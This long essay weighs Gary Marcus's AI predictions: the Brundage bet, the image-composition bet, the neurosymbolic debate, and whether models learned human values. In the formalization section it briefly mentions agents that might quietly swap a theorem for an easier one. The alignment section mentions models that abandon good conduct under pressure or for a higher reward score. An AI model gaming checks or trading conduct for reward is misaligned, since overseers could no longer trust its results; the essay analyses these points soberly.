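Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet. On December 30, 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. With p as the probability that Brundage wins, his side breaks even when

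p × 2,000 = (1 − p) × 20,000, so p = 20,000 / 22,000 ≈ 0.91

Brundage therefore has to be about 91 percent sure of winning for the bet to make sense financially. Marcus needs to be only about 9 percent sure, but someone who was 95 percent sure would accept the same odds even more happily. Both men warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. They also promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charities. Brundage's break-even point is still 91 percent if he would otherwise have given his $20,000 to a charity of his own choice.

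In early January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance and Brundage 17 percent. If they were right, Brundage's expected loss was about $16,000. But they may have underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that even people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting had expected too little.

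A panel that both men accept will decide the bet by judging whether each task is technically feasible with modest resources, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A task can count even if no company has attempted it. Ten completely separate systems would not qualify, but some tailoring to each task is allowed.

The table shortens the tasks and gives a rough estimate of where each one stood in December 2026:

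| | Task | Words open to dispute | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a new movie, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | "know when to laugh" | Probably close |
| 2 | Read a new novel and answer questions about plot and motives | "reliably" | Probably feasible |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality | "obvious hallucinations" | Arguable |
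| 4 | Learn the basics of a new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | "almost any" | Arguable |
| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing a case | "cogent, persuasive" | Arguable |
| 6 | Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or with a non-expert | "reliably", "bug-free" | Arguable |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction | "little or no human involvement" | Not met |
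| 8 | Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | "little or no human involvement" | Not met |
| 9 | Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | "paradigm-shifting", "little or no human involvement" | Arguable |
| 10 | Convert proofs from the literature into a form a program can check | "arbitrary", 20 papers out of 20 | Probably feasible |

Brundage needs AI to manage eight of the ten tasks, so he can't win without at least one of tasks 7, 8 and 9, as a commenter on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten also pointed out. If AI manages only one of those three, it must also manage all seven of the others. If each of the seven had an independent 90 percent chance, that would happen only 48 percent of the time (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). The tasks aren't independent, since a better model would probably improve at most of them, but the threshold is still demanding.

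### Stories, obituaries, games and briefs

The evidence on the first five tasks is mostly indirect. A leading model can read a 100,000-word novel in one go, so length is no longer the obstacle it was in 2022. In January 2025 Metaculus gave a 99 percent chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030. A model that answered 49 of 50 questions correctly would probably beat most readers, but a strict judge could still object to the one it got wrong. Movies add timing, facial expressions and jokes, which are harder to grade.

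Artificial Analysis measured high guessing rates for some models, which is a reason to doubt that AI will succeed at obituaries. But a model can look things up, as a human obituary writer can, and the terms exclude only "obvious" hallucinations. Legal briefs must contain no invented cases. A separate program could check every citation against a database, but the harder question is whether the argument would persuade a court.

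GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that AI can do task 4. But the games in that test are small and turn-based, and task 4 covers "almost any new video game", which would include fast three-dimensional ones.

### Programs of more than 10,000 lines

AI agents now write programs many times longer than task 6 requires. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes porting Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude ported about 535,000 lines of Zig in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), one engineer, backed by a team, led most of the work and said the AI cost about $120,000.

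GitHub spent well under the suggested $1 million on AI. The work took three and a half months, which is more than ten person-weeks, but it involved 80 times as much code as the task requires.

Neither project quite fits the task, however. A rewrite starts from a working program, which specifies the desired behavior far more exactly than a description in English could. The people in charge were also expert programmers, so the projects don't show what a non-expert could get by describing an idea. Almost no software of this size is free of bugs, so good human teams would also fail if the judges took "bug-free" literally. AI may well pass if the judges ask only for no more bugs than such a team would leave.

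### Turning proofs into code

Proofs in journals leave out steps that an expert reader can supply. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in the language of a proof checker such as Lean, with every step filled in. Autoformalization means having AI do this, and it advanced very quickly in 2026.

In January, *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (2026) reported that language models had formalized much of a standard topology textbook for about $100 in subscription fees. By April, *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) had covered all 39 sections of that book in another proof checker, with no gaps. About 83 percent of the interaction ran automatically, and humans mainly corrected the model's bad habits, such as picking the easy goals first. The same month, *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal et al., 2026) reported that 30,000 Claude agents had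 formalized a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages within a week.

That project turned a book written in ordinary language into 130,000 lines of machine-checked code. This might seem to satisfy task 6, though few readers of the bet would have had a library of proofs in mind.

The best evidence for task 10 comes from the mathematician Scott Armstrong, who wrote on October 4 in *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026) that formalizing research-level mathematics had gone from possible to easy in six months. Armstrong and collaborators had formalized several major theorems and recent papers in two to three weeks. Formalizing one 145-page paper took about 36 hours and produced 270,000 lines.

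Armstrong gives a coordinating agent the written proof, and the agent maps which statements depend on which others. It then writes the most important statements in Lean and freezes them so other agents cannot quietly replace a theorem with an easier one. Cheap models write most of the remaining code, and better models check and repair it. Armstrong recommends two $200 subscriptions and a server for running many agents at once.

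A human still has to choose the sources and set up the agents, but that should not disqualify the method. Only tasks 7, 8 and 9 require "little or no human involvement", and the bet allows weeks of human effort.

The required score is a bigger obstacle. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the original wording, Marcus and Brundage added a test in which the system must convert all 20 papers from a set covering different areas. A system that succeeds on 95 percent of papers would pass only 36 percent of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). A system would need to succeed on almost 97 percent to have an even chance of passing. The papers may use only results that are already in formal libraries, or that can be traced back to them within N extra pages, but the published terms list N as "TBA". Armstrong's examples also come from a fairly narrow part of mathematics.

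The judges will also have to read the formal statements. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that this statement means the same as the one in the paper. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) raised this point in *On mass-produced math* about the proofs that OpenAI released in October, 42 percent of which had a complete Lean certificate.

### Books, screenplays and discoveries

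AI is furthest from success on tasks 7 and 8. *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year review of AI forecasts, judged that models clearly could not yet turn a one-paragraph prompt into at least ten hours of first-rate interactive fiction. That is a different art form, but a prize-winning novel seems at least as hard. Task 7 also requires both fiction and non-fiction.

The mathematics results make task 9 arguable. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the Riemann proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. The proof was also a surprise. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that in September 2024 Marcus chastised an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve the problem. But Levent Alpöge guided Claude for months, which is hard to describe as the "little or no human involvement"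 that the task requires.

OpenAI's October results do better on that point, although people chose the problems. Leech and colleagues rated at least three of the results as Fields Medal level, and estimated that each result took about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

A judge would also have to decide whether a proof counts as a "paradigm-shifting" scientific discovery. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and most readers in 2024 would probably have pictured something like a new drug or a law of physics. On that reading, AI has not yet done task 9, though a judge who counts mathematics as science could reasonably disagree.

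### Marcus's own count

On September 2, 2026, Marcus wrote that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". Nobody had formally tested AI on the tasks, so a strict judge could have agreed with him. But two whole textbooks had been formalized by then, and Armstrong's post appeared a month later.

In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote on October 7 that the new system could be a real step toward AGI or just a clever use of Lean, and complained that OpenAI had not disclosed its method. On November 22, he argued that the Riemann proof did not mean AGI had arrived, but he did not update the count.

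Litt was quicker to concede his own bet. In March 2025 he bet against AI writing a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal, and by August 2026 he had given up, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*.

### Scott Alexander's picture bet

The bet that has ended was about compositionality in AI-generated images. In 2022 the image generator DALL-E 2 often drew the right things in the wrong arrangement. Given a prompt for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander expected a few months of research to fix such mistakes. A reader called Vitor replied that the mistakes showed DALL-E 2 lacked an internal world model, and that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", or as hard as building general intelligence.

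They bet $100 on five prompts. One was for a library scene in stained glass, where a raven holding a key sits on a woman's shoulder. A model could make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, by June 1, 2025, at least one of the ten was right in every detail for three of the five prompts. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle disputes.

Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He thought Google's Imagen had got three prompts right. Imagen did not generate images of people, so he had asked for robots instead. Readers objected, and Surge AI, a data-labeling company, had its staff check the pictures. They accepted only one of the three, because the llama had no clear bell on its tail and the red basketball was closer to orange. Alexander then withdrew his claim.

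Forecasters also expected success too early. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a 90 percent community forecast that a model would satisfy Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, during 2023. In January 2024 he accepted the images for only two of the five prompts. In late 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Google's newer model four out of five, while Alexander gave it three.

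On June 1, 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. In Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander argued that what we call "real understanding" is just matching deeper patterns. He also admitted that GPT-4o had failed a harder prompt about a fox with a newspaper, a basketball and a raven. The win took about three years, while he had first expected it to take a few months.

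In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result but rejected the conclusion, because the prompts had been public for three years and companies could have trained their models on similar pictures. Within minutes he found new prompts that GPT-4o got wrong. One was for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a three-headed bear, and the model failed four times in a row.

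This is a good reason not to treat five prompts as proof of mastery. But Marcus also reported that GPT-4o could draw a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which DALL-E 2 would probably have got wrong. Memorizing Alexander's prompts would not explain that success.

Marcus predicted that clear failures would still be easy to find in late 2027 because of "limitations inherent in LLMs", and he offered Alexander another bet. He had found half a dozen in less than an hour, which a scorer could use to define "easy". Image models have improved since then. In April 2026, Willison (2026) showed a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle while a police car chases them. However, one good picture can't settle whether failures are still easy to find.

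### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI will not do three of five listed tasks in 2029 (Marcus, 2022) | Undecided | The deadline is still ahead, though proofs are nearly done and code is close |
| AI will not be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Marcus, 2024) | Held | Musk has since moved his own forecast to the end of 2027 |
| AI will do fewer than eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 (Marcus's side, 2024) | Undecided | A year remains, and Brundage still needs a prize-level book, screenplay or discovery |
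| Image models will not draw three of five scenes by June 2025 (Vitor, 2022) | Failed | GPT-4o drew all five |
| Clear failures of composition will still be easy to find at the end of 2027 (Marcus, 2025) | Undecided | Models have improved, but the test is a year away |

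## Who gets the credit when learning and symbols are combined?

Today's strongest AI systems pair a neural network with tools that let it write and run programs, search databases, and check proofs in Lean. Gary Marcus calls such systems neurosymbolic and says their success confirms his forecast that deep learning would need symbols. His opponents reply that the networks learned to use symbols people already use, which is different from having structure built in. The two sides largely agree about what these systems contain, so the dispute is mainly about what the critics originally claimed.

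### Marcus's case

In 2026 the source code leaked for Claude Code, the program through which Anthropic's model Claude works on software. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus pointed to a 3,167-line component that works largely as a big set of if-then rules, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. On May 12, he wrote on X that Claude Code had 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code. He called its success "complete vindication for everything I have said since 2001".

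Marcus had made a similar argument a year earlier in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025). Since 2023, OpenAI had been letting its models run programs in Python. When Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4, the model scored much higher on a difficult exam with tools than without them. Marcus contrasted this with a 2018 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said recent progress came from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside". If that was the rival view, Marcus has clearly won the argument about tools. François Chollet also considers it obvious that a language model with a code interpreter is neurosymbolic.

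Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, define the field broadly enough to include any method that supports neural networks with reasoning mechanisms. One of their main examples is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, in which a language model guides a search for proofs and Lean verifies them. In a footnote, they raise the question of whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. They "gloss over the point", although much of the credit for Claude Code depends on it.

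### The opponents' case

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", that general methods that use more computing power keep outperforming methods based on human insight. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that Sutton still thinks adding hand-crafted symbolic parts is "probably a mistake". His view is hard to defend as a general rule, since a calculator helps a model with arithmetic.

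A more modest but stronger objection is that companies give networks access to Python, but the networks learn from text and rewards how to write a program, read the result and select the next step. Marcus's claim that companies are "innately building in that capacity, rather than learning it" is true of the access but not of the skill. Programmers were using Python long before language models existed, and the fact that it reduces a network's mistakes doesn't make it innate to the network.

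The word "neurosymbolic" may also be too broad. Marcus notes that all of the world's software relies on symbol manipulation. If using such software is enough to qualify, nearly any network becomes neurosymbolic once someone turns it into a product. Even GPT-2, which Marcus calls a pure language model, needs an ordinary program to choose each next word and feed it back in. Long lists of if-then rules are common in payroll software too, so finding them in Claude Code doesn't show that the rules do the reasoning.

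To show that the rules matter more than scaling, Marcus would need a comparison, such as one between a much older model with the same 500,000 lines of code around it and the newest model in a very simple program. He reports no such test. His *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* singles out "version 4.6" of Claude Code as impressive, but 4.6 is the version number of the Claude model, not of the software around it, so he seems to have noticed a difference made by a better network.

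### Four places for structure

Much of the disagreement disappears once we ask where the structure is:

| Place | Example | Critics who wanted it there |
|---|---|---|
| Innate in the network | Grammar or physical laws that are present before training | Chomsky; Marcus in 2001 and 2022 |
| Learned inside the network | A mechanism that attaches "John" to "lover" | Lake would accept this; Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument allows it |
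| In the training data | Computer code, textbook proofs, exercises generated by a program | None made it central |
| In outside tools | Python, a search engine, Lean | Kambhampati; Marcus in 2018, in part |

Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain why thought is systematic, for example why someone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John." A tool that a person consults can't explain this, because the link between the two thoughts has to be in the person's own thinking. Marcus's 2001 hypotheses were also about what is inside the mind, so the tools in Claude Code can't vindicate everything he has said since then.

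They better fit his 2018 proposal that learning should handle perception and symbols should handle inference. But developers have mostly divided the work differently. In AlphaProof, the network generates proof steps and the symbolic program checks them. In Claude Code, the network chooses edits, and ordinary software opens the files and runs the tests. Subbarao Kambhampati's proposal that language models should generate plans and external programs should check them came closer to this arrangement.

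Marcus asked for more in December 2022, when he ended his list of predictions for GPT-4 by writing that trustworthy AI would need "genuinely new architectures" with explicit knowledge and world models "at their very core". A program that a network can call is not at the network's core. Marcus seems to agree, since he wrote in 2025 that AI would need far more integration than a "mere bolt-on", and that leaving language models at the core might be a mistake. On May 27, 2026, he stated the vindicated claim more modestly, as the view that neurosymbolic tools "have to be part of the solution", which is much easier to defend than "everything I have said since 2001".

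### When a success counts as "mere implementation"

Defenders of symbols have another reply, which applies even to a network with no tools. A pocket calculator adds by carrying digits, and its transistors implement that rule. A complete description of the transistors would explain how the calculator carries digits without refuting the claim that it does. Fodor and Pylyshyn likewise held that if a neural network turned out to process structured symbols, it would only be implementing the symbolic account, which would still be the right theory of thought.

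This means their opponents lose either way. A network theory either fails to explain systematicity or, according to *Systematicity redux*, explains it by implementing a language of thought, a system of mental symbols that combine by rules, as words do in sentences.

The reply is reasonable when someone has deliberately wired a network to process symbols, but it becomes a problem when the only evidence of implementation is that the network succeeds. The early networks that failed to carry out new "jump" commands would then support the theory, and so would Lake and Baroni's later network, which passed the same test. The same difficulty arose in 1994, when *On being systematically connectionist* listed several models that were supposed to meet the challenge and noted that it was generally unclear whether they did.

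*Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (Rosenbloom, 2023) redefines a symbol broadly as an atom, something that is distinct from other atoms and cannot be broken down into them. Each unit in an ordinary neural network then qualifies as a symbol with a number attached. Rosenbloom says openly that this allows the successes of neural networks to count as evidence for symbol systems. But a network meets this definition before it has learned anything, so the definition can't help us predict what networks will fail to do.

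The theory becomes testable if its defenders specify how symbols must behave. In algebra, x + x = 2x whatever x is, so the rule is independent of what fills the variable. In trained networks, roles are only partly independent of what fills them. Millière argues that calling this a language of thought would trivialize the idea. Defenders can insist on complete independence, but people may not meet that standard either, since they also reason worse about unfamiliar content. Defenders can instead accept partial independence, which networks can learn. Neither choice shows that anyone has to build symbols into the network.

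### Symbols that networks learn

Researchers can now look for symbol-like mechanisms inside a network instead of inferring them from its successes. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the kind of pattern that Marcus played to infants. They gave the open model Llama3-70B two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern made from arbitrary words, then the first two words of a third. The model supplied the right final word 95 percent of the time.

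Yang and colleagues traced this to three groups of attention heads, the components that let a Transformer look back at earlier words and copy information from them:

1. In early layers, heads compare the words in each example and mark the last one as a repeat of the first (role A) or of the second (role B).
2. In middle layers, heads predict which role should come next.
3. In later layers, heads look up the word that fills this role in the unfinished example.

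To test whether the heads did this, the researchers prepared pairs of prompts in which the same word ended an example but had a different role. When they copied the early heads' activity from one prompt into the other, the model's answer shifted toward the one that the first prompt's rule would give. The probability of the right answer also soon fell to zero when they switched off the most important heads, but when they switched off the least relevant ones, they had to switch off almost all of them to get the same effect.

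This is much better evidence of symbol processing than a high score would be. Yang and colleagues say their results contradict the claim that networks need innate symbol machinery, but support the older claim that abstract thought needs symbols of some form. They add that the mechanism is only approximate, because the heads also keep some information about the particular word. The study covers one simple task in one model, and a Transformer starts with some relevant structure, including a built-in way to compare words.

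Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested whether that structure is necessary. They trained small networks from scratch on similar patterns, then replaced a network's internal representation of role A with that of role B, or the reverse. If the network relied on these roles, its answer should switch to the one the other rule would give. The answer almost never switched after training on 200 different examples, but always switched after training on 100,000. More variety had a similar effect. With a vocabulary of 100 words, the answer switched 5 percent of the time in networks that had learned two rules and 95 percent of the time in networks that had learned ten.

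Then they removed attention altogether. A plain layered network, similar to the ones Marcus criticized in the 1990s, switched its answers 100 percent of the time in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the Transformer. On this task, at least, symbol-like roles came from varied data, and the Transformer's design only made learning faster.

Li and Webb also ran a test similar to training a network only on sentences in which Mary is loved, then asking about one in which she loves someone. In some training sets, each word appeared in only one role, A or B, and the test reversed the roles. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, while the plain network with 10,000 words got everything right. However, replacing A with B was much less effective when roles were fixed, so it isn't certain that the networks passed by using the same mechanism. The test words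 also came from the training vocabulary, whereas Marcus's infants heard syllables they had never heard before. His old point that a network may do nothing sensible with a unit it has never used therefore still stands.

Networks can also learn to follow variables through a program. If a program sets a to 5, b to a and c to b, then c is 5. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) describes a Transformer that learned to trace such chains whatever their length and to ignore irrelevant assignments.

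Griffiths and colleagues suggest settling the dispute with a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who noted that we can explain a bird's flight by the principles of lift or by how its feathers and muscles work. Symbols may best describe the problems that minds solve, such as forming grammatical sentences, while neural networks may better describe how minds approximately solve them. Fodor and Pylyshyn made a stronger claim, that symbols were part of the mechanism itself. Griffiths and colleagues leave that possibility open but say it now needs new evidence.

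The critics do have an important point, because networks have shown these abilities only after training on language, code and other data from symbolic systems. A critic can therefore say that the structure was in the training data all along. That seems right, but the original claim was that designers have to build the structure in, and they don't have to if a network can acquire it from textbooks.

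### Taking the tools away

Removing a system's tools is a direct way to find out how much they contribute. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, provides a rough comparison. In 2024, AlphaProof and its companion program AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

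In 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's limit of nine hours over two days. OpenAI said its model used neither tools nor the internet.

The problems were different each year, so the seven-point difference doesn't measure the value of Lean. But the gold scores show that a network can reason at this level without a proof checker. They are hard to reconcile with Belle and Marcus's suggestion that a solver separate from the language model is "unavoidable" for logical reasoning. Marcus could reply that reasoning models try several solutions and combine the results, which he counts as a classical symbolic technique. He could also reply that developers may have used symbolic checkers during training. That is a good point, since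 a network keeps what it learned from a tool even when it can't use the tool in the contest.

Tools matter more for other tasks. Marcus cites a study in which models did much better on puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi when they could write and run code. Lean, a symbolic program that checks proofs, also let volunteers confirm the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, even though the proof is 17.4 million lines long, according to Scott Aaronson. Lean deserves much of the credit for our confidence in that proof, but little for its ideas.

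### What built-in structure achieves

Nicky Case and Nora Danger tried the opposite experiment with AlexNot, a system they introduced in 2026 that contains no neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes how it solves the colored-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. AlexNot looks for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid, on the principle that a short program that fits the examples has probably captured the rule. It improves candidate programs through a process modeled on evolution. Built-in pattern-matchers guide the search, using concepts that nearly all people share, such as movement, counting and sameness.

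AlexNot scored 13.33 percent on the public puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary computing and $0.000035 per puzzle. This is an achievement for a program that wasn't trained on huge amounts of data, though it is far below Gemini 3 Deep Think's 84.6 percent. Hidden puzzles are a better test, because people can study public ones while designing a program.

Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that had won the 2025 contest with about 24 percent. The combined system scored 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard. The two figures may come from different sets of hidden puzzles, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that AlexNot solves some puzzles that NVARC misses, as Marcus would expect. Case and Danger say they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

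Robotics provides similar evidence. Marcus describes a Tufts University study that compared learned robot-control models with a hybrid that included a symbolic planner. On a three-block Tower of Hanoi task, the hybrid succeeded 95 percent of the time and the best learned model 34 percent. On a four-block version it had not seen before, the hybrid succeeded 78 percent of the time, while the learned models failed completely. The hybrid also used nearly 100 times less energy. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher whom Scientific American interviewed, needed 700,000 training examples for a neural network to answer questions about objects in a scene with 99 percent accuracy. With symbolic techniques, a tenth as many were enough.

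These results support the critics' view that structure saves data and computation, but they don't show that learning can't succeed without it. Marcus acknowledges that the Tufts system was built for its task, and that he would prefer a general system that could work out the structure it needs. So far, the most general systems have learned most of their structure.

### Verdicts

The verdicts depend partly on how we read Marcus's words. In the table, a strict reading means taking them at full strength, and a generous reading means taking them in the weakest sense that is still fair.

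Read in the ordinary way, Marcus's 2018 concern about prior knowledge was wrong, because language models can apply Newton's laws and combine results from many fields. A generous scorer could take him to mean that nobody can insert a law into a network and be sure the network will follow it, which is still largely true. But Belle and Marcus concede that a network may also fail to follow rules that designers add to its training objective, so neurosymbolic methods haven't completely solved the problem.

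His fifth prediction, that GPT-4 "by itself" would not be a general intelligence, was correct with or without that qualifier, since GPT-4 wasn't one even with tools. The phrase "by itself" is weak evidence that he foresaw today's agents, because his fourth prediction was that other programs could not reliably use GPT-4's output.

The seventh prediction needs two verdicts. Marcus expected the field to move within a decade from a pure focus on scaling to "integrating" language models with many other techniques. Most readers in 2022 would probably have counted Python and Lean among those techniques, so I favor the generous verdict on the first part. He also expected trustworthy general AI to come from systems with more built-in knowledge, and no trustworthy general AI exists yet.

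| Claim | Strict reading | Generous reading | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning is poorly integrated with prior knowledge (2018) | Failed | Partly held | Models use established knowledge well, but nobody can guarantee that they will obey it |
| GPT-4 by itself will not be a general intelligence (prediction 5) | Held | Held | It was not one with tools either |
| By the end of 2032, the field will move from scaling alone to combining models with other techniques (prediction 7) | Undecided | Held | Tools are now standard, but large networks are still at the core |
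| Trustworthy general AI will come from systems with more built-in knowledge (prediction 7) | Undecided | Undecided | Nobody has built trustworthy general AI of any kind |

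## Did learned systems acquire human values?

Marcus predicted that, with GPT-4, alignment would "continue to be a critical, unsolved problem". Few experts disagreed in 2022, and few would today. The structure-first critics gave a more controversial reason, which was that a system trained only to find patterns could have no concept of harm and so could not try to avoid it. If they were right, developers should build in the missing concepts, but if the systems have the concepts and misbehave anyway, developers need a different remedy.

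### The missing concept of harm

Marcus and Davis (2019), in *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, state the argument most briefly: "If all you can calculate is statistical correlation, you can't conceptualize harm." They wanted machines that grasp time, space and causality from the moment of assembly. Such machines, they wrote, could follow general instructions like Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm. They also expected "some other worries" to go away, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario in which a powerful machine instructed to make paper clips turns the whole world into them.

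Their book *Rebooting AI*, from the same year, also treats understanding as the basis of good conduct. Trujillo (2023), in *A Phenomenological Reply to Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis’s Rebooting AI*, quotes a passage calling for machines capable of significant harm to understand the consequences of their actions and "factor human well-being into the decisions they make". In *Don’t trust AI until we build systems that earn trust*, an Economist interview that accompanied an excerpt from the book, Marcus said that "we can't just leave values to chance" and that a household robot would have to recognize the value of human life before it left the factory.

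In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus doubted that learning could supply the understanding needed for moral judgment. He argued that judging whether a character in a story acted morally takes a mental model of what happened, and that statistics about which words occur together had not reliably produced one. He wrote that expecting such models to emerge from ever more text was "like waiting for a miracle".

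He went further in a 2021 Carnegie Council podcast interview, *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*. He said that learned systems had "no values built in" and that nobody could program in a simple instruction like "Don't say anything mean-spirited". He concluded that the problem of toxic language "is never going to be solved" with such models. This claim of impossibility is much riskier than the prediction about GPT-4.

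Chomsky and colleagues made another prediction in 2023. They described moral thinking as limiting otherwise limitless creativity with ethical principles. They called ChatGPT and similar programs "constitutionally unable to balance creativity with constraint", and said such programs would either endorse ethical and unethical decisions alike or refuse to commit to anything.

Writing alone, Ernest Davis had been less worried about making machines ethical. In *Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence*, Davis (2015) disputed Bostrom's view that ethical behavior is an especially difficult problem for AI research. He suggested choosing some admirable people who are now dead and instructing the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He reasoned that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would know about these people from reading their biographies.

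### Four abilities

All of these claims run several abilities together. Suppose John asks a chatbot to help him hide a gambling debt from Mary. The chatbot might be able to:

1. predict that most people would think this wrong;
2. explain why, and when hiding a debt might be excusable;
3. decline, or suggest something better, when John asks in the ordinary way;
4. still decline when John keeps pushing, or when helping him would earn it a higher score.

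A successful con artist understands human values very well but has no interest in acting on them. A gentle dog can be trusted not to bite but couldn't explain why biting is wrong. So neither understanding nor good conduct guarantees the other, and evidence of one may be weak evidence of the other.

### Predicting and explaining moral judgments

A few weeks before Marcus's podcast interview appeared, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released a network trained to make moral judgments, using 1.7 million examples of people's own. *Delphi* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reported that the network could handle some changes of context. For example, it judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing a bear to save your child was okay, and that killing a bear to please your child was wrong. Human judges agreed with 92.1 percent of its answers, compared with 52.3 percent for GPT-3 without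 special training. Jiang and colleagues concluded that size alone does not give a network human values, which at the time supported the critics.

Users soon found embarrassing failures. Delphi approved of genocide if it made everybody happy. The prompt's cheerful ending apparently outweighed the rest of it, which is the shallow pattern matching Marcus had described.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) raised a different objection in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They argued that crowd workers' opinions describe what some people think, and that a system that presents them as a verdict turns this description into a moral standard. This is a serious problem, but explicit concepts wouldn't solve it, because somebody would still have to decide whose concept of harm to build in. Marcus, answering a comment on his GPT-4 predictions, agreed that people have no perfect consensus on values but thought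 there was enough agreement to get started.

General-purpose models have since overtaken Delphi without its specialized training. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the columnist's. Such ratings partly measure how well the advice is written, and GPT-4o may have learned from earlier columns, which are online. But the model still had to apply what it had learned to the details of each letter, and readers found its reasons convincing.

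People tend to judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports that the models did this more strongly than a representative sample of Americans. Most of the models also leaned toward answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice even though the choice stayed the same. The researchers traced these biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

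Models are uneven at moral judgment, as they are at reasoning. A person who changed their advice whenever a friend rephrased the question would be a poor adviser, but we wouldn't say they had no concept of harm. It is also hard to see how a system without that concept could write advice that people prefer to a professional ethicist's.

### How developers train for good conduct

A language model fresh from pretraining continues text. If it sees John's request, it may continue with a helpful plan, a lecture or another request from John, since all of these occur in its training data. Developers use preference training to make some continuations much more likely than others. The usual version has four steps:

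1. People write good replies to sample requests, and the network learns to imitate them.
2. The network writes two or more replies to each new request, and people choose the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score that predicts these choices.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first network so that its replies get higher scores.

In the third step, the predicted probability that people prefer reply A to reply B depends on the difference between the two scores:

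P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

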